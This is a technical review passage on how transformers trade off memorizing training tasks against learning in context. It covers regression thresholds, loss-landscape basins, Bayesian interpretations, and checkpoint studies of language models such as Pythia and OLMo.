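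Long training runs on urns partly support Wurgaft and colleagues. Networks trained on 256 urns for 2 million steps, or on 512 urns for 10 million, did switch to memorizing, but later than the formula predicted. In other runs with a constant learning rate, the drift toward memorization leveled off well before it was complete, which the formula does not account for. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes brought the networks back to the predicted curve, but this effect was fragile. In regression, it worked when the learning rate rose to its maximum over the first 500 steps but failed when the rise took 5,000.

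Carroll and colleagues' score also predicts that every network will eventually memorize, whatever the number of tasks, but their experiments don't show this either. Too little training doesn't convincingly explain the failure, because their networks with 362 to 724 tasks did best on new tasks between steps 28,000 and 40,000 and then stayed close to ridge for the remaining 110,000 steps or more. Networks may instead become harder to change. In a similar regression transformer, many weights shrank to almost zero late in training. Carroll and colleagues saw signs of a comparable phase in their networks at about the time memorization should have begun, but they reach no firm conclusion.

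A limit on the network's capacity would make it keep the general method permanently, which would not contradict either formula. Both formulas assume that the network can carry out the memorizing predictor accurately, and Gibson and colleagues infer that it no longer can above about 7,000 Markov chains.

It is harder to judge whether such a limit also applies to regression. The 362 tasks at which Carroll and colleagues' networks continued to match ridge regression amount to only 2,896 coefficients, and the network has 2.65 million weights, so storing the coefficients can hardly be the problem. But computing dMMSE also requires comparing every stored task with the context, which may be much more demanding. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which is weak evidence for a capacity limit. A stronger test would be to take a network that already computes dMMSE for thousands of tasks,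 for instance because it was first trained with a signal that identified the task, and continue with ordinary training. If its loss stayed below that of ridge regression, limited capacity could not be what prevents other networks from learning dMMSE.

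## Does the training loss determine which solution is learned?

The training loss does not determine the solution by itself. In regression, dMMSE alone has the lowest possible training loss, but transformers trained on enough tasks follow ridge regression instead. In the image experiments, copying labels and recalling them both give the right answer on every training sequence, so their losses are nearly equal. The outcome also depends on the network's initial weights and on how long it trains.

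### Four different claims

The statement that one training objective can produce different solutions can mean four things.

| What stays the same | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The loss formula | The training tasks | Regression networks follow dMMSE with 64 tasks and ridge with 32,768 |
| The loss formula and the training data | The random seed | Near the threshold, some networks memorize and others learn in context |
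| The whole training run | The time | A network first matches ridge and later moves toward dMMSE |
| The training loss | The solution | Copying and recall on images, at least approximately |

The first claim is the least surprising, because the loss is an average over the training data, so new tasks change both the loss and its minimum. Even a perfect learner would compute a different dMMSE for every set of tasks. In regression, the network surprisingly doesn't reach the minimum.

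In Nguyen and Reddy's networks, different seeds led to different solutions, which supports the second claim. But runs that learn different solutions can also differ in training loss. In Kirsch and colleagues' image experiments, the runs that generalized had a lower training loss than those that memorized, so the memorizing runs had reached a worse solution.

The evidence for the third claim comes from Panwar and colleagues' regression networks and Singh and colleagues' long training runs on images. In the image runs, the training loss kept falling as in-context learning faded, so the later solution also had the lower loss.

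Only the fourth claim would mean that the objective doesn't favor one solution over another. It is also the hardest to establish, because two equally accurate solutions can still differ slightly in loss.

### Regression has one exact minimum

With squared error, the best prediction for any context is the average value of y given that context. A prediction that misses this average by an amount e adds e² to the expected error. If the tasks come from the training set, dMMSE computes exactly this average, so for any network

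training loss = loss of dMMSE + average squared difference from dMMSE

where the average runs over training sequences. The distance from dMMSE that Raventós and colleagues measured on training tasks is therefore the network's excess training loss, apart from a constant factor.

In the earlier example with two training tasks, +1 and −1, dMMSE's estimate of the task has an average squared error of about 0.07 after one example with x = 1, while the ridge estimate has an error of 0.20. A network that follows ridge therefore has a clearly higher loss than necessary.

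An untrained network is far from both ridge and dMMSE, so its loss can fall all the way as it approaches ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks move closer to both predictors at once. Above the task diversity threshold, the loss stops falling, or falls extremely slowly, before the network reaches dMMSE.

A transformer with exactly the lowest training loss would have to follow dMMSE on every context, including those from new tasks, because Gaussian noise can take any value and so any training task can produce any context, however improbable. Suppose the only training tasks are w = +1 and w = −1, and several examples with x = 1 have an average y of 0.5. The examples look like a new task, w = 0.5, but they most likely come from +1 with unusual noise, and the best estimate is still close to +1. Without noise, the training tasks could not produce such a context, so the network's answer to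 it would not affect the loss.

### Why new tasks hardly affect the loss

Such contexts can occur in training, but they quickly become very rare as the number of examples grows. If the task is +1 and every x is 1, the average y is 0.5 or lower in about one in 44 sequences with four examples, one in 32,000 with 16 examples, and one in a billion with 36.

The same holds for eight coefficients and 16,384 training tasks, where a new vector is typically at a distance of about 1 from the nearest stored one. After 15 examples, the odds favoring the new vector over that neighbor are typically around e³⁰, or ten trillion to one. A sequence from a training task almost never produces odds this high in favor of a new task.

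A predictor can have nearly the lowest possible training loss and still solve new tasks. Take a Bayesian predictor whose prior gives 99.9% to the two training tasks and 0.1% to a new task from the bell curve. On training sequences, the average probability it assigns to a new task is at most 0.1%, so its predictions barely differ from dMMSE's. But after 36 examples with an average y of 0.5, it assigns more than 99.9% probability to a new task and predicts as ridge would.

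Ridge's higher training loss thus comes from how it handles ordinary training sequences, not from its ability to solve new tasks. Using dMMSE on the training tasks and ridge on tasks far from them would add almost nothing to the training loss, but the transformers didn't learn this combination at either extreme of task diversity. With 32 training tasks, they followed dMMSE even on tasks far from the training tasks. With tens of thousands, they followed ridge even on the training tasks. Neither result could have been predicted from the size of the loss alone.

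### Do copying and recall have the same loss?

In the long image runs, each character always had the same label during training, but the in-context tests give characters labels that differ from their training labels. A network's answers on these tests therefore can't affect its training loss, so two networks could have identical training losses and give opposite answers on every test sequence. In regression, the answers on the in-context tests have a tiny effect on the training loss.

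Copying a label from the context, recalling it from training, and using stored pairings to select between the labels in the context all give the right answer on every training sequence. The small network in Singh and colleagues' later study ended up using the third strategy, but the objective and the training data alone could not have shown this. Swapping the two labels in the context separates copying from selection, because copying then gives the new label and selection gives the one from training.

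Two solutions with equal accuracy can still differ in loss, because logarithmic loss keeps falling as confidence in the correct label rises. In Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model, the scores for copying and recall add up. A score of 5 from copying alone gives a loss of 0.0067, and another 2 from recall lowers it to 0.0009. Even a network that copies perfectly can therefore reduce its loss by also storing labels, and one that recalls perfectly can reduce its loss by also copying. The loss approaches zero only as the scores grow without limit, so no finite set of weights minimizes it, and which solution the network learns depends on how fast each score grows.

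Copying may also have a slightly higher loss in the long run, because irrelevant labels in the context always receive some attention. Singh and colleagues suggested that this is why recall eventually replaces copying in the image experiments. Their networks trained for tens of millions of steps after they stopped making errors, which is long enough for a small difference in loss to matter.

Bryan Chan and colleagues studied cases where memorization and in-context learning can in principle predict equally well. In some, in-context learning persisted, and in others the network used both strategies side by side. They suspect that the result then depends on how well each strategy predicts after limited training. When the final losses are equal, the speed of learning may therefore determine which solution the network learns.

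### Comparing solutions by averaging weights

A trained network is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the training loss assigns a height to every point. A basin is a valley in this landscape. To test whether two networks lie in the same basin, researchers average their weights and measure the loss of the resulting network:

barrier = loss at the midpoint − average loss of the two networks

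If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks probably found versions of the same solution. A large barrier is harder to interpret because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in different orders, and averaging their weights then combines neurons that play different roles.

Raventós and colleagues used this test to compare networks trained on M regression tasks with networks that received a new task for every sequence. They trained four small networks for each M and four with unlimited tasks. All shared the same initial weights, inputs and noise, and differed only in the task vectors. They paired each network trained on M tasks with each unlimited-task network, which gave 16 pairs for each M, and measured the loss on the M tasks used to train the first network in the pair. The six pairs of unlimited-task networks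 served as a baseline.

The barrier was large with few tasks and small with about 8,192 or more. With many tasks, the two kinds of network also had more similar weights. A network that could have memorized its tasks ended up close to networks that had nothing to memorize, which supports the view that it had learned the general method and was not on its way to memorizing the tasks.

The match with the diversity threshold is only approximate. The small network's threshold lies between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, so a network trained on 4,096 tasks was above it, but a barrier still separated that network from the other kind. The shared starting point and inputs also make a low barrier more likely. The test can't show whether a memorizing solution with a lower loss exists elsewhere in the landscape, or whether longer training would reach it.

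### The same text data, different rules

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found separate basins even among networks trained on the same data. They studied copies of Google's language model BERT that had been further trained to classify text. The copies started from the same pretrained weights, and their training differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the added output layer.

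In one task, the network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. A network that only checks whether the sentences share words accepts both. This shortcut works on much of the ordinary data, so Juneja and colleagues used a test set on which it fails.

Barriers were low between networks that did well on this test set, and also between networks that did badly. Barriers between the two groups were much higher, even though the researchers measured them on ordinary data. In a related task, recognizing questions with the same meaning, some networks near the boundary between the groups moved to the better one late in training. Networks deep inside either group moved further into it, so more training would probably not have corrected those in the worse group.

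This is a cleaner example of the second claim than the split near the diversity threshold, because the data and almost all the initial weights were identical. The comparison is still imperfect, since the groups also differed somewhat in their accuracy on ordinary data. Networks that did well on the special test set could also still rely on shortcuts. In the sentence task, the larger group did well on that set and was sensitive to sentence structure, but it tended to use a different shortcut, accepting any sentence that was a grammatical part of the first.

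### Is the general solution Bayesian?

Xie and colleagues described in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference over the concepts in the training data. Raventós and colleagues agree for networks trained on few tasks, but call the general solution, ridge regression, "non-Bayesian". They do so because the network was trained on M fixed tasks, and a Bayesian predictor whose prior matched this training distribution would be dMMSE. They don't dispute that ridge regression is the Bayesian predictor for tasks drawn from a bell curve.

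Panwar and colleagues tested the Bayesian account more widely, mostly with a new task for every sequence. In one experiment, each task had ten coefficients, of which the first was always 3 or −3 and the others came from a normal distribution. The transformer's error was almost exactly that of the Bayesian predictor for this mixture, whatever the number of examples. The task vectors they inferred from the transformer's predictions also matched those of the Bayesian predictor.

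They also tested whether transformers favor simple functions when several functions fit the context. They used sums of waves with up to ten frequencies, where lower frequencies make simpler functions. The network did not favor low frequencies when all ten were equally common in training. When either low or high frequencies were more common, it favored those. Its bias thus came from the training data, as the Bayesian account predicts.

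The Bayesian account failed when the training data covered only some of the possible functions. Each function was a weighted sum of ten products of input coefficients, chosen from 55. There are about 29 billion such sets of ten, and training used between 10 and 5,000 of them. When trained on few sets, the network did badly on new ones. When trained on thousands, it did equally well on new and trained sets, but worse on the trained sets than when there were few. A Bayesian predictor limited to the trained sets would have kept its advantage on them. Panwar and colleagues therefore treat the Bayesian account as a good description with exceptions, and suggest that the exceptions come from what networks tend to learn early in training.

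Wurgaft and colleagues reply that we should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They apply Bayesian inference at two levels. Within a sequence, a predictor infers the task from the examples. Over the course of training, the network in effect infers which predictor to use, with a prior that favors simple ones. At this second level, ridge can be the Bayesian choice even though dMMSE has a lower training loss, as long as dMMSE's advantage in loss does not yet outweigh its greater complexity.

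Much of this disagreement is about which prior matters. Raventós and colleagues are right that the prior within a sequence does not match the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues' argument is consistent with that. Nearly any reasonable predictor could be called Bayesian if the prior can be chosen freely, so the label is informative only if something other than the network's behavior determines the prior. Wurgaft and colleagues partly meet this condition because they measure complexity by file size, but they fit the strength of the preference for simplicity to the networks. Their formula also gives additional training data less weight than Bayes' rule requires. They conclude only that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian under these assumptions.

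### What can one infer from the training objective?

Knowing that a network predicts the next item is not enough to tell which method it uses. The small transformers trained on Markov chains did nothing but predict the next state, but some looked up stored chains and others worked out the probabilities of a chain they had never seen. They are a counterexample to the common argument that a language model can only reproduce patterns from its training data because it "only predicts the next token", meaning the next word or part of a word.

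Even if the best possible predictor of some data must use a certain method, a model trained on that data may not use it. In regression, the best possible predictor is known exactly, and networks trained with task diversity above the threshold compute something else. A low training loss is also not enough to identify the method, since a predictor can come very close to the minimum loss and still handle new tasks differently from the best predictor.

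The training objective is a better guide to which solution a network learns when considered together with the data. If every training sequence has a new task, as in Garg and colleagues' experiments, memorizing tasks cannot produce a low loss, so a low loss is evidence of a general method. If the tasks repeat, both memorization and a general method can reach a low loss, and telling them apart requires testing the network on new tasks or examining its circuits. The direction of change during training is also sometimes predictable, because when in-context learning fades, a solution with a lower training loss usually replaces it.

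None of these experiments shows that a network has goals or makes plans. Raventós and colleagues mention that a learning algorithm that nobody built into a network could be harmful, and they cite earlier work on the risks of learned optimization. But their networks only output a number for each input and take no actions. Ridge regression and dMMSE are both ways of predicting y, based on different assumptions about which tasks can occur. Switching from one to the other changes those assumptions, but it isn't evidence that the network has acquired a goal of its own. The experiments do show that networks can give the same outputs on all their training data and different outputs elsewhere. Testing whether the same is true of goals would require experiments with networks that take actions and whose choices reveal what they pursue.

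## Do the results hold for language models?

Some of the results hold for language models, which can both recognize familiar tasks and learn new rules from examples, with the balance between the two changing during training. But none of the studies below finds a diversity threshold in text, and in-context abilities mostly grow or fluctuate rather than fade permanently. The clearest case of fading involves words that a model has never seen.

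The main obstacle is that nobody can count the tasks, M, in ordinary text. Translating English into French could be one task, one task per subject area, or thousands of word pairings, and each choice gives a different M. Researchers therefore rely on prompts for which recall and learning in context give different answers, and they compare checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved during training.

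### Recognizing a task or learning one

Pan and colleagues applied their tests with random and arbitrary labels to three families of language models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights. They used 16 classification data sets on subjects such as sentiment and hate speech.

With random labels, which allow only recognition, accuracy was above chance but hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 percentage points above chance. With arbitrary symbols as labels, which require learning, small models did poorly and large ones improved steadily with more examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with normal labels. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

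In regression, by contrast, a larger network could need more tasks before it stopped memorizing. The two results are compatible, because small language models may lack the capacity to carry out a general method well even if text contains enough variety to favor one.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) looked for the attention heads behind each ability in six models with 3 to 34 billion weights. Recognition heads raise the scores of all the candidate labels, such as "positive" and "negative", while learning heads raise the correct label's score relative to the others. The two groups overlapped little. Induction heads mostly resembled recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for recognition, but only around the middle for learning.

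This seems to contradict the Markov chain experiments, where induction heads carry out the general method. Part of the conflict comes from the word "recognition", which here means identifying the possible labels. An induction head that attends to what followed each earlier "Sentiment:" would identify them without retrieving any stored task.

In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked recognition and learning through the training of Pythia, OLMo and other models with public checkpoints. Accuracy with random labels and accuracy with arbitrary labels often moved in opposite directions from one checkpoint to the next, in some models more than half the time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as competition between the two abilities. But two unrelated, fluctuating scores would also do this almost half the time, so only the highest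 rates are good evidence of competition.

They also found that models with more intense competition ended up worse at in-context learning, with a correlation of −0.59. Model size could explain part of this, because competition was weaker in the larger Pythia models.

### Copying random sequences

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) avoided familiar tasks by using random tokens. The prompt contains a random sequence, some unrelated tokens and then the start of that sequence again, and the model has to continue the sequence. The training text is extremely unlikely to contain the same sequence, so the model almost certainly hasn't memorized the answer.

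At the end of training, every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights continued these sequences correctly at least 93% of the time. The ability appeared between steps 512 and 1,000 of 143,000. Copying appeared early, as it did in the small networks, but was still there when training ended.

The copying method was not fully general. It was less reliable for rare tokens than for common ones, and this gap stopped shrinking after about 20,000 training steps and was about as large in big models as in small ones. Other simple rules were much harder to learn from examples. When the rule was to repeat the second of four random words, the largest Pythia model was right only 22% of the time. Accuracy at translating single words from examples improved gradually over most of training.

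### From copying an example to applying a rule

A model can also use the context in a shallow way, by copying from a similar example. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with invented words. A prompt might define the endings "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many, then give examples of three of the four combinations, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud. The model has to produce the fourth, the word for many big wugs. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the most similar example gives "wug-or-um". The endings change with every prompt, so a model can't have memorized them.

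Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight preferred the correct one and three were in between. Size did not determine the result. A 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied the answer, while a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model applied the definitions.

Yang, Guo and colleagues followed the change during training by blocking the model's attention to one part of the prompt at a time and measuring how much its preference between the two answers shifted. In OLMo-2-7B, the model with the most checkpoints, the requested word ("many" in the example) became more influential than the misleading ending long before the answers improved.

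| Change in OLMo-2-7B | Tokens of training text |
|---|---|
| The requested word influences the answer more than the misleading ending does | 336 to 630 billion |
| The model picks the correct form out of four more often than chance | About 1.5 trillion |
| The model writes the correct form without being given choices | About 3.6 trillion |

Someone measuring only accuracy would have missed the first change. But events don't always follow this order. Of 16 other training series, only four ended above the accuracy criterion, one partly met it and eleven stayed below it. In some series, the misleading ending regained its influence for a while.

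During training, the small networks often replaced a general method with memorized tasks. In this experiment, both strategies rely on the context, and the more demanding one emerged later in training. The results therefore show that in-context learning can keep improving over trillions of tokens, but not how it competes with memorization.

### Sudden swings between checkpoints

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested cases where memory and context directly conflict. They gave checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus examples with familiar labels swapped, so that a review praising a film was labeled negative. A model that relies on memory labels the next favorable review positive, while one that learns from the examples labels it negative. On some data sets, small models consistently used the usual labels, while larger ones often used the swapped labels.

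The same model often switched between the two answers as training went on. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping and found it in other tests too. In one, the answers to a series of subtraction and addition problems are 1, 2, 3 and so on, until a final problem such as 68 − 60 breaks the pattern. OLMo3-32B solved 81% of these final problems after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was stable.

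Random jitter in the weights doesn't seem to explain the swings. A single additional training step hardly changed the answers, even with a high learning rate, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which dominates.

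To test this, they continued training an intermediate checkpoint on data selected from different stretches of the original run. Data from stretches that had favored the number pattern kept the model following that pattern, and data from stretches that had favored calculation kept it calculating. This supports their explanation, but they tested it on only one task.

These reversals differ from the transience in small networks, which lost in-context learning slowly and did not regain it. They also make it risky to infer a trend from two checkpoints. A researcher who tested OLMo3-32B only at 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens would conclude that the model had lost an ability that returned soon afterward.

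### Words the model has never seen

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest parallel to transience. It tests whether MultiBERTs, copies of BERT trained from different random seeds, can tell nouns from adjectives by their position in a sentence. A person can guess that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" without knowing the word.

Anand and colleagues replaced the noun and adjective in sentences like "The dog is happy" with random embeddings, which contain no stored information about any word. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained on ordinary sentences, to predict each replacement's part of speech from the vectors in the model's seventh layer. They call success on words with random embeddings structural in-context learning.

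The probe's accuracy on random words rose sharply early in training and then fell to chance. Reliance on context for known words declined much more slowly. For these words, Anand and colleagues compared probes on the seventh layer with probes on the embeddings alone, which don't encode context. The seventh layer's advantage shrank over hundreds of thousands of steps, faster for common words than for rare ones. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", the probes increasingly classified a word by its usual part of speech instead of its position.

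The probe results have a weakness. As embeddings come to contain a word's part of speech, a probe trained on known words can rely on this information. It can then fail on random words even if the model still represents their position in the sentence. But a test without a probe gave a similar result. Anand and colleagues gave Pythia-1.4B syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and compared the probabilities of Z and Y as the next word. When X, Y and Z were letters of the alphabet, accuracy approached 100% during training. When a random embedding replaced X, accuracy rose early and then fell below chance.

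### Resetting the embeddings

To preserve the ability, Anand and colleagues replaced all the embeddings with new random ones every 1,000 steps. They tested this on small transformers trained on an artificial version of the noun and adjective task, not on the MultiBERTs. Accuracy on random words peaked early and then disappeared with ordinary training, but became almost perfect with resets. The resets also left the networks unable to store anything about particular words.

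When the resets stopped after an initial phase, the networks both memorized common words and used the context for rare and unseen ones. A penalty on large weights preserved in-context learning in the image experiments but not for unseen words.

A variant of this method also worked on a pretrained language model. Anand and colleagues trained GPT-2 large for 2,000 more steps on Wikipedia text. At each step they replaced about 10% of the tokens with random embeddings, and afterward they restored the original embedding table. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen word rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with known letters barely changed (93.3% to 92.3%). Ordinary training on the same text left accuracy on unseen words well below chance.

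The added training contained no syllogism exercises, so GPT-2 probably already had a method for solving them and failed because it processed unfamiliar embeddings incorrectly. Results on the artificial task support this explanation. With ordinary training, the learned embeddings of nouns and adjectives formed clusters far from any random embedding, and the model lost its ability to handle random words at about the same time.

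At the end of training, Pythia-1.4B copied random sequences of known tokens almost perfectly but failed on syllogisms that contained an unseen token. It seems to have lost the ability to handle unfamiliar inputs while keeping much of its in-context learning. The image networks lost more, since they stopped using new labels even for characters they knew well.

### Storing eight facts

Bryan Chan and colleagues tested whether memorizing facts can make a large language model ignore its context. They further trained, or fine-tuned, Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions about where a person lives. Four questions used real names and cities, such as Kaitlyn in Kingston, and four used invented ones, such as Trrrrqe in Qtbnaaa. After fine-tuning, the model correctly answered all four questions with real names and two of the four with invented names.

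They then added a contradictory sentence to each question, for example that Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg. Before fine-tuning, the model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. After fine-tuning, it gave that answer four times. It gave the memorized city twice, for Kaitlyn and Trrrrqe, and a garbled name such as "Kxxh" the other two times. The probability of the memorized city rose for every person, even when the model still answered from the context. For Kaitlyn, it rose from less than one in 100 billion to 89%.

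The experiment shows that stored facts can override the context in a real language model. It doesn't show a general loss of in-context learning, because every test question concerned a person from the fine-tuning data. The garbled names might indicate wider damage, but they could also come from the unusual spelling of "Kjheergg". When the added sentence named Toronto instead, the fine-tuned model nearly always followed it.

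The model learned six of eight cities by fine-tuning, but could repeat any city it had just read. Repeating a city is a very easy test, however, and doesn't show whether a model can draw more conclusions from a fact it learned by fine-tuning or from one it has just read.

Other work on fine-tuning has found similar results. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a finding by Goyal and colleagues that models rely more on stored knowledge after fine-tuning on many examples whose answers they had already learned. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three instruction-following data sets and found that few examples depend on earlier context. Marking the context-dependent examples during fine-tuning improved performance on tasks that require context.

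Training data can also teach a model to copy from the context when it shouldn't. In *Contrast Matters* (2026), one translation model was trained only with context examples similar to the sentence it had to translate. When it later received unrelated examples, it sometimes repeated one of their translations word for word. A model trained with a mixture of similar and dissimilar examples translated the sentence instead. In the image experiments, frequent matches in the context similarly taught networks to copy.

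### Does practice on many tasks carry over to new kinds?

In the regression experiments, models trained on enough tasks learned a method that worked on new ones. Yang, Guo and colleagues tried something similar with language models. They continued training SmolLM2-1.7B on ordinary text, but replaced 3% of it with short artificial documents that each defined word endings and then used them. The documents shared no invented words or endings with the test.

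Initially, the model assigned 82% of the two answers' combined probability to the copied one. After 50 million tokens, that share was close to zero, and the model wrote the correct form 56% of the time. By the end of training, it almost always did. Ordinary passages that define a term and later use it had no such effect, even after a billion tokens.

The improvement did not extend to other kinds of rules. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 8 billion weights on similar documents. All five reached or approached a perfect score on the word endings, but none improved, by the researchers' criterion, on two outside tests of combining rules. Two models got worse on one of those tests.

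A different kind of practice generalized further. A language model rewrote real passages as exercises that define a label or rule and then ask a question that can be answered only by using that definition. SmolLM2-1.7B classified texts with made-up labels more accurately after fine-tuning on 57 million tokens of these exercises than after fine-tuning on the original passages. Accuracy was 17.6 percentage points higher on a set of questions, 17.2 points higher on encyclopedia entries and 3.7 points higher on questions from a web forum. The exercises included none of these data sets. But the model did not improve on the word endings, and it got slightly worse at reasoning about relations described in the prompt.

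These results resemble those of Goddard and colleagues. Unless the training tasks covered a wide range, their networks solved new regression tasks only when these were close to the training tasks. The artificial documents supply many different tasks, but all of one narrow kind. The comparison is loose, because the distance between a word-ending rule and a classification rule can't be measured as an angle, as it can between regression tasks.

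Yang, Guo and colleagues did not vary the number of task types while keeping the amount of data constant, so their experiments can't show whether there is a threshold. The same question arises for instruction tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful answers. To answer it, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different numbers of task types, with the same total number of examples, and test them on types that were not in any copy's training data.

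### Reasons to expect a similar pattern, and reasons for doubt

Words in text come in clusters, and some are more common than others. The same was true of the data on which small networks learned both to copy from context and to recall from their weights. Large models, like small ones, contain induction heads and form task vectors. Bryan Chan and colleagues add that every document begins without useful context, so storing information in the weights is always of some use to a language model. Their theory would therefore predict recall for common material and in-context learning for rare material, which is what Anand and colleagues found for nouns and adjectives.

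The strongest reason for doubt is that the small experiments kept the number of tasks, M, fixed throughout training, so the same tasks kept recurring. A language model usually sees most of its text only once or a few times, and new text keeps introducing new names, formats and rules. If the number of tasks grows with training, the model may never get enough training on them to memorize them. But common facts and formats recur very often, so a model could still rely on memory for those.

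Model size makes it harder to predict whether a language model will memorize tasks or learn in context. A model with billions of weights can store far more tasks than a two-layer network, which should favor memorization. But it can also maintain several methods at once, and larger models were better at following swapped or arbitrary labels. The small experiments usually trained on one kind of task at a time, so they provide little evidence about how a model divides its capacity among thousands of kinds.

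A direct test would add artificial tasks to ordinary training text. Researchers could include the same number of short coded messages in each training run, but use 100 different codes in one run and 100,000 in another. Testing checkpoints on new codes would show whether the model learns to decode them from examples, how many training codes this requires and whether the model keeps the ability as training continues. None of the studies described here varied the number of tasks in this way, so there is no measured diversity threshold to compare with the one in regression.
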